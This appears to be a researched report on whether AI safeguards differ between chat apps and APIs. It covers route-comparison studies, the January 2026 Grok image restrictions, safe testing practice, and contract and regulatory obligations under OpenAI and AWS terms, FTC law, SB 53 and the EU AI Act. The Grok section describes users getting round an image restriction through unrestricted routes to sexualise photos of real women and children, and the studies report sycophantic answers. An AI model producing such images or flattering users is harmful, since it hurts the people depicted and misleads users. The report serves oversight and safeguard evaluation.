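| Lipphardt and colleagues | October 2025 | Moderation of sensitive statements | 100 statements, two models, one answer per route | Small differences according to people, larger ones according to AI judges |
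| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | API in October 2025 | Response to delusions | 56 conversations of 20 turns | App better for GPT-4o, API better for GPT-5 |
| Wang and colleagues | March to May 2026 | Accuracy, bias, sycophancy | Seven systems, nine benchmarks, five runs | API scores 3.4 points higher on average |
| Encarnación and colleagues | One week in 2026 | Bias and safety questions | 401 questions, three runs, search on and off | Direction depended on search for one benchmark |
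| *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* | Published November 2026 | Sycophancy | Four models, 57,000 answers | App usually more sycophantic |

Lipphardt and colleagues make the most direct comparison and conclude that the web apps moderate more than the APIs, but their human graders' judgments only weakly support this. The graders judged Gemini's web answer more moderated for six statements and its API answer more moderated for four. For ChatGPT, the split was three to one. If the two routes moderated equally, chance would produce splits at least this uneven more often than not.

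The size of the gap, and for Gemini its direction, depends on the grader. The differences were larger when AI models did the grading. GPT-4o's split for Gemini was 18 to 9, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 42 to 6. For ChatGPT, Claude's split was 78 to 5, but only 14% of those moderation judgments matched the human graders'. A separate classifier labelled 89% of Gemini's API answers as moderated, against 78% of its web answers, which is the opposite of the main conclusion.

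The researchers also put the same instruction in the system prompt on the API but at the start of the user's message on the web, and a model may treat the two placements differently. The human graders were co-authors, and the paper doesn't mention hiding the route from them.

Encarnación and colleagues found that the search setting changed which route was more accurate on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. The API scored 88.5% against ChatGPT's 85.9% with search off, but 80.6% against ChatGPT's 84.4% with search on. A customer who tested only one setting could have chosen the wrong route for its product.

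They also argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. This would be a serious problem for a weapons filter, but their evidence is six refusals of questions about social bias. The correct response to those questions was to choose one of the options, so refusing wasn't necessarily safer.

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models personality tests and found lower hostility scores through the API than in the apps. This is further from a test of safeguards, because hostility scores don't measure whether either route would block a harmful request.

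### Grok's image restrictions in January 2026

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photos of real women and sometimes children into sexualised images. Many did this on X, Musk's social network, by replying publicly to Grok's account. Users could also reach Grok's image tools elsewhere on X and in a separate Grok app, so restricting one route left others open.

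Grok announced on X that image generation and editing were "limited to paying subscribers". According to Thubron's *Grok image generation is now paywalled on X amid AI "undressing" controversy* (2026), users soon found that the limit applied only to public replies. People who didn't pay could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its mobile app, and the separate Grok app hadn't changed.

In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. X said it would also block people from generating such images through the account and "in Grok on X" in places where they are illegal. It limited image creation and editing through the account to subscribers. Arora (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk’s Grok To Stop Creating Undressed Images Of Real People* that it was unclear how Grok would detect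 whether an image showed a real person.

The announcement named the Grok account and Grok on X but not the separate app, so it was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Verge found that people in the UK could still use free accounts on X to undress real women in images, even though the regional block was supposed to apply there, according to Thubron's *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (2026).

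| Route | First restriction | Mid-January announcement | What users or journalists found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies to Grok on X | Subscribers only | No revealing edits of real people; subscribers only | First restriction applied here |
| Grok elsewhere on X | None | Blocked where illegal | Still possible in the UK with free accounts |
| Separate Grok app | None | Not named | Open to non-subscribers after the first restriction |
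| xAI's API | Not stated | Not named | No test reported |

The journalists' tests are good evidence that the restriction could fail, since one example is enough to show that. They don't show how often it failed or whether one route was safer than another. Finding that out would require sending the same permitted requests through each route and counting how many were blocked.

Problems continued after January. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). People could still view these images, but that alone doesn't show that Grok was still making new ones.

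In August, xAI launched a new image editor on the web and in its iOS app (iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026)), so January's results may not describe the current version. The legal consequences are still unfolding, and *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that several plaintiffs blame Grok for naked images made from photos of them as children.

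### Getting permission and avoiding a ban

A company testing a safeguard can look like an attacker. Repeated risky prompts could get its account suspended, or make OpenAI apply stricter checks to the account partway through, in which case the rest of the test would measure a different configuration. Harmless prompts reduce both risks. A separate test account protects the company's product only if OpenAI doesn't link the two accounts.

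Automated testing can break an app's rules even when the prompts are harmless, because, as Wang and colleagues warn, the terms of service may restrict automated browsing, including for research. They sent no more than 150 prompts in any three hours and waited two hours whenever they reached a provider's limit. Sending 373 prompts to an app three times each would take about 22 hours at that rate, even without interruptions.

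Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate the web apps but couldn't submit their prompts that way, so they entered them by hand. Encarnación and colleagues used automated browsers and rotating proxies, which send requests from changing network addresses. A company shouldn't copy that method without permission, because it can look like an attempt to avoid limits or a ban.

Before testing anything the rules might forbid, the company should get written permission that names the accounts, routes, dates and types of prompt. Permission from OpenAI wouldn't bind Microsoft, so a test of Astra on both OpenAI's API and Azure may need two agreements. The company should also agree on when to stop and how to report a serious failure privately.

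A researcher testing an image filter should never use a real child's photo, or an adult's photo without that person's consent. X said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content, and its announcement made no exception for testers.

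## Finding which promises are binding

A test can show that a classifier isn't running on an endpoint, but not whether the company was obliged to provide one. That depends on who promised the classifier, to whom, and who can enforce the promise. A statement in a launch post may not be part of any customer's contract, though a regulator can still act on it if it misleads people.

### Who promises what to whom

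A reader can start with the exact wording of the claim, such as OpenAI's statement that it monitors "all tool-using inference" with Astra, and then look for the same promise in each document below.

| Document | Who makes the promise | To whom | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post or system card | AI developer | The public | Mainly regulators |
| Safety framework | AI developer | The public | In California, the Attorney General |
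| Usage policy | Customer | AI developer | AI developer, by cutting off access |
| API contract | AI developer and customer | Each other | Either of them |
| Cloud host's terms | Cloud host and customer | Each other | Either of them |

A safety framework is the document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and reduces the most serious risks. A usage policy lists banned uses but includes no promise that a filter will block them.

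Two people using the same tool can be under different contracts. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code when someone uses it through a Free, Pro or Max plan, and its commercial terms when they use it through the API. A company whose engineers sign in with personal accounts may therefore have no contract with Anthropic for that work.

### What OpenAI promises its API customers

The one promise in OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 that could cover a safeguard is a warranty that the services will conform "in all material respects with the Documentation". Apart from that warranty, OpenAI provides the services "as is" and does not guarantee that they will meet the customer's requirements.

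The value of that warranty depends on what counts as "Documentation". OpenAI's technical guides for the API seem more likely to qualify than a launch post or a system card. If only the guides count, a customer who relied on the broad claim about monitoring could hold OpenAI only to the narrower claim in the guides.

OpenAI can also change what it provides. If an update "materially reduces" what the services can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to end the contract. Removing a misuse classifier might not count, since the model would answer more requests afterwards. A separate clause lets customers end the contract if OpenAI substantially weakens its security measures, but the five days run from the update itself, so a customer could miss the deadline before noticing the change.

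The agreement makes the customer responsible for much of what happens in its own product:

- The customer is responsible for everything its end users do through its app.
- It must decide whether the model's answers are accurate and appropriate for its purpose.
- If someone sues OpenAI over the customer's app, the customer may have to cover OpenAI's costs.

OpenAI's liability is usually limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A tutoring company that spends $3,000 a month could therefore recover at most $36,000, even if a missing filter cost it more. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

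A newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. A copy of OpenAI's business terms that ConductAtlas stored in July still included the clause that OpenAI doesn't guarantee the services will meet a customer's requirements. Customers should check the other clauses, including the definition of "Documentation", in the version they accepted.

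They also need to read OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, which override the main agreement where the two conflict. OpenAI normally protects API customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright. A customer loses that protection if it disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant filtering or safety features that OpenAI provided. Beta services, including the Agents API while it is in beta, come with no warranty.

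A customer that depends on a particular safeguard should try to get it written into the contract. The clause should name the safeguard, the model and the endpoint, and require OpenAI to give notice before removing the safeguard. Small customers may lack the bargaining power to get one. A written answer from OpenAI's support team is better than nothing, but the customer should check whether the contract excludes promises made outside it.

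### What changes on a cloud host

AWS's standard Customer Agreement, as it stood in 2025, offered services "as is", without a promise like OpenAI's that they would conform to their documentation. It made customers responsible for their end users and generally limited AWS's liability to 12 months of payments for the service involved. AWS was more generous about notice, promising 12 months before it discontinued important functions, with exceptions for security and other reasons. Large customers may have negotiated different terms.

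AWS treats other developers' models on Bedrock as third-party content, which comes with the developer's own licence terms. A company that uses Claude there has to read both AWS's and Anthropic's terms. These may include no promise from AWS about Anthropic's classifiers, or from Anthropic about how AWS runs them.

The customer's own duties carry over more reliably when it switches routes. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary of the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, Anthropic's rules apply to people who reach Claude through cloud providers as well as through its own API. A 2025 version of Anthropic's terms for US government customers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, also requires customers and their users to follow the usage policy. A company that switches routes can therefore remain bound by every restriction on its own behaviour, with no assurance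 that Anthropic's safeguards still apply.

### When a true statement can mislead

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead people.
2. The people it is likely to mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
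3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone, and a literally true statement can still mislead because of what it leaves out. Suppose a company says its model "is protected by our weapons classifier", which is true of its chat app. A software firm considering the API could reasonably think the classifier runs there too, especially if the sentence appears on a page selling both. A correction in an appendix might not be enough, because the FTC considers the impression the whole advertisement gives.

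The FTC's case against Workado raised a similar problem. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to work only on academic writing, and that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado settled, agreeing to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support with reliable evidence, and the FTC finalised the order that August. No court decided whether Workado had broken the law, but the case shows that the FTC will object when a company advertises a result to customers who use the product under different conditions from those that produced it. Similarly, a score from a protected app may not apply to a bare API.

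Customers can't sue under the FTC Act. States have their own consumer-protection laws, and eight states used theirs to sue OpenAI in October. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, the states allege that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI defends its safety measures.

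Arab News also points out that the allegations may all date from before August, when the teen version of ChatGPT launched. A later safeguard doesn't make an earlier claim accurate, so anyone who relies on a safety claim should save a dated copy of the page.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating the AI industry. On 14 October, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC could use these documents to compare the safeguards the companies described to customers with the ones they ran.

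The FTC uses these demands to find out whether particular conduct was unfair or deceptive (Legal 500, *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay*, 2026). It has a different power for general market studies. A demand therefore means that enforcement is possible, but not that the FTC has found a violation.

On 26 October, the FTC also required Anthropic executives to testify. On 4 November, Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that the agency had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony. Anthropic warned in the paperwork for its planned stock market listing that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

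Most of the coverage concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. None of the reports says the FTC is examining whether safeguards differ between access routes, although its requests are broad enough to include that.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. When a covered developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that includes the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework.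 Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

The list doesn't include access routes, so a company could meet the requirement without mentioning that a classifier runs in its app but not on one of its endpoints.

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises binding. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so a commitment to run a weapons classifier on every route has more legal force in that framework than in a launch post. The law also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their framework.

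These rules leave out most of the safeguards that matter to a school or a companion app. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A misleading claim about a biological weapons classifier could therefore break SB 53, but one about a bullying filter would not.

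The law also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added this exception by amendment and also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can be fined. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and only against large developers.

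The Attorney General may also have trouble learning that a safeguard is missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law includes no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and that enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The advocacy group wants stronger regulation, but its description matches the text of the law. If a safeguard is missing from a single endpoint, a customer's own test could be the first evidence of it.

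### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and give certain information to companies that build the model into their own products. Both sets of documents must cover the model's "methods of distribution". The developer of a homework app in the EU therefore has a legal basis for asking how the model is distributed and what its limitations are. The public is entitled to much less, mainly a summary of the training data.

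Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories list a model's distribution channels, such as apps and APIs, on the Code's documentation form. In a separate report to the AI Office, they describe their safety mitigations and the limitations of those mitigations.

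Officials could compare the two documents and ask whether each mitigation runs on each channel, but the Code doesn't clearly require companies to break the information down by channel. It also allows them to publish only a summary of the safety report, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act, as in force in December 2026, requires a company to tell the public which safeguards run on which route. SB 243 comes closer for companion chatbots, whose operators must publish their crisis protocols.

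### One missing classifier

Suppose an invented company advertises that "every request to Model X passes through our weapons classifier". The classifier runs in its chat app and on its newer API endpoint but not on an older one. A firm that makes a chemistry homework app uses the older endpoint and later finds that the model has answered a dangerous question. These facts would help to decide whether the firm or a regulator had a case:

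| Question | Stronger case | Weaker case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company say? | "Every request" | "Requests in our chat app" |
| Where did it mention the exception? | Nowhere, or in an appendix | Next to the claim |
| What did the firm know? | It saw the claim before choosing the endpoint | The company had told it about the gap |
| Did another safeguard do the same job? | No | Yes, and it worked about as well |
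| Did the classifier matter to buyers? | They would have chosen another endpoint | They would have bought the same service anyway |
| How did the company respond? | It knew about the gap and kept the advertisement | It corrected a brief fault quickly |

The endpoint's capabilities also matter. The invented company can't defend its claim the way OpenAI can defend leaving Chat Completions unmonitored, because the invented company's older endpoint answers the same chemistry questions as its newer one.

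The firm's contract claim would depend on whether the documentation promised the classifier on that endpoint. If the technical guide listed the exception, the firm might lose even though the advertisement was wrong. If the guide repeated the advertisement's promise, the firm would still have to prove its losses from the missing classifier, and a liability limit could keep the payment small.

The FTC would ask whether the advertisement was likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something that mattered to them. It wouldn't need to show that the firm had lost money or that anyone had misused the model. The company might argue that software developers know to read the technical guide before choosing an endpoint. That argument would be weaker if the company also advertised to schools, whose staff are less likely to read the guide.

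California's Attorney General could consider SB 53 if the company was large enough, because a weapons classifier helps to manage catastrophic risk. Good faith would matter more under SB 53 than it would to the FTC. But it would be much harder to argue good faith if an engineer had warned by email, before the advertisement appeared, that the older endpoint had no classifier.
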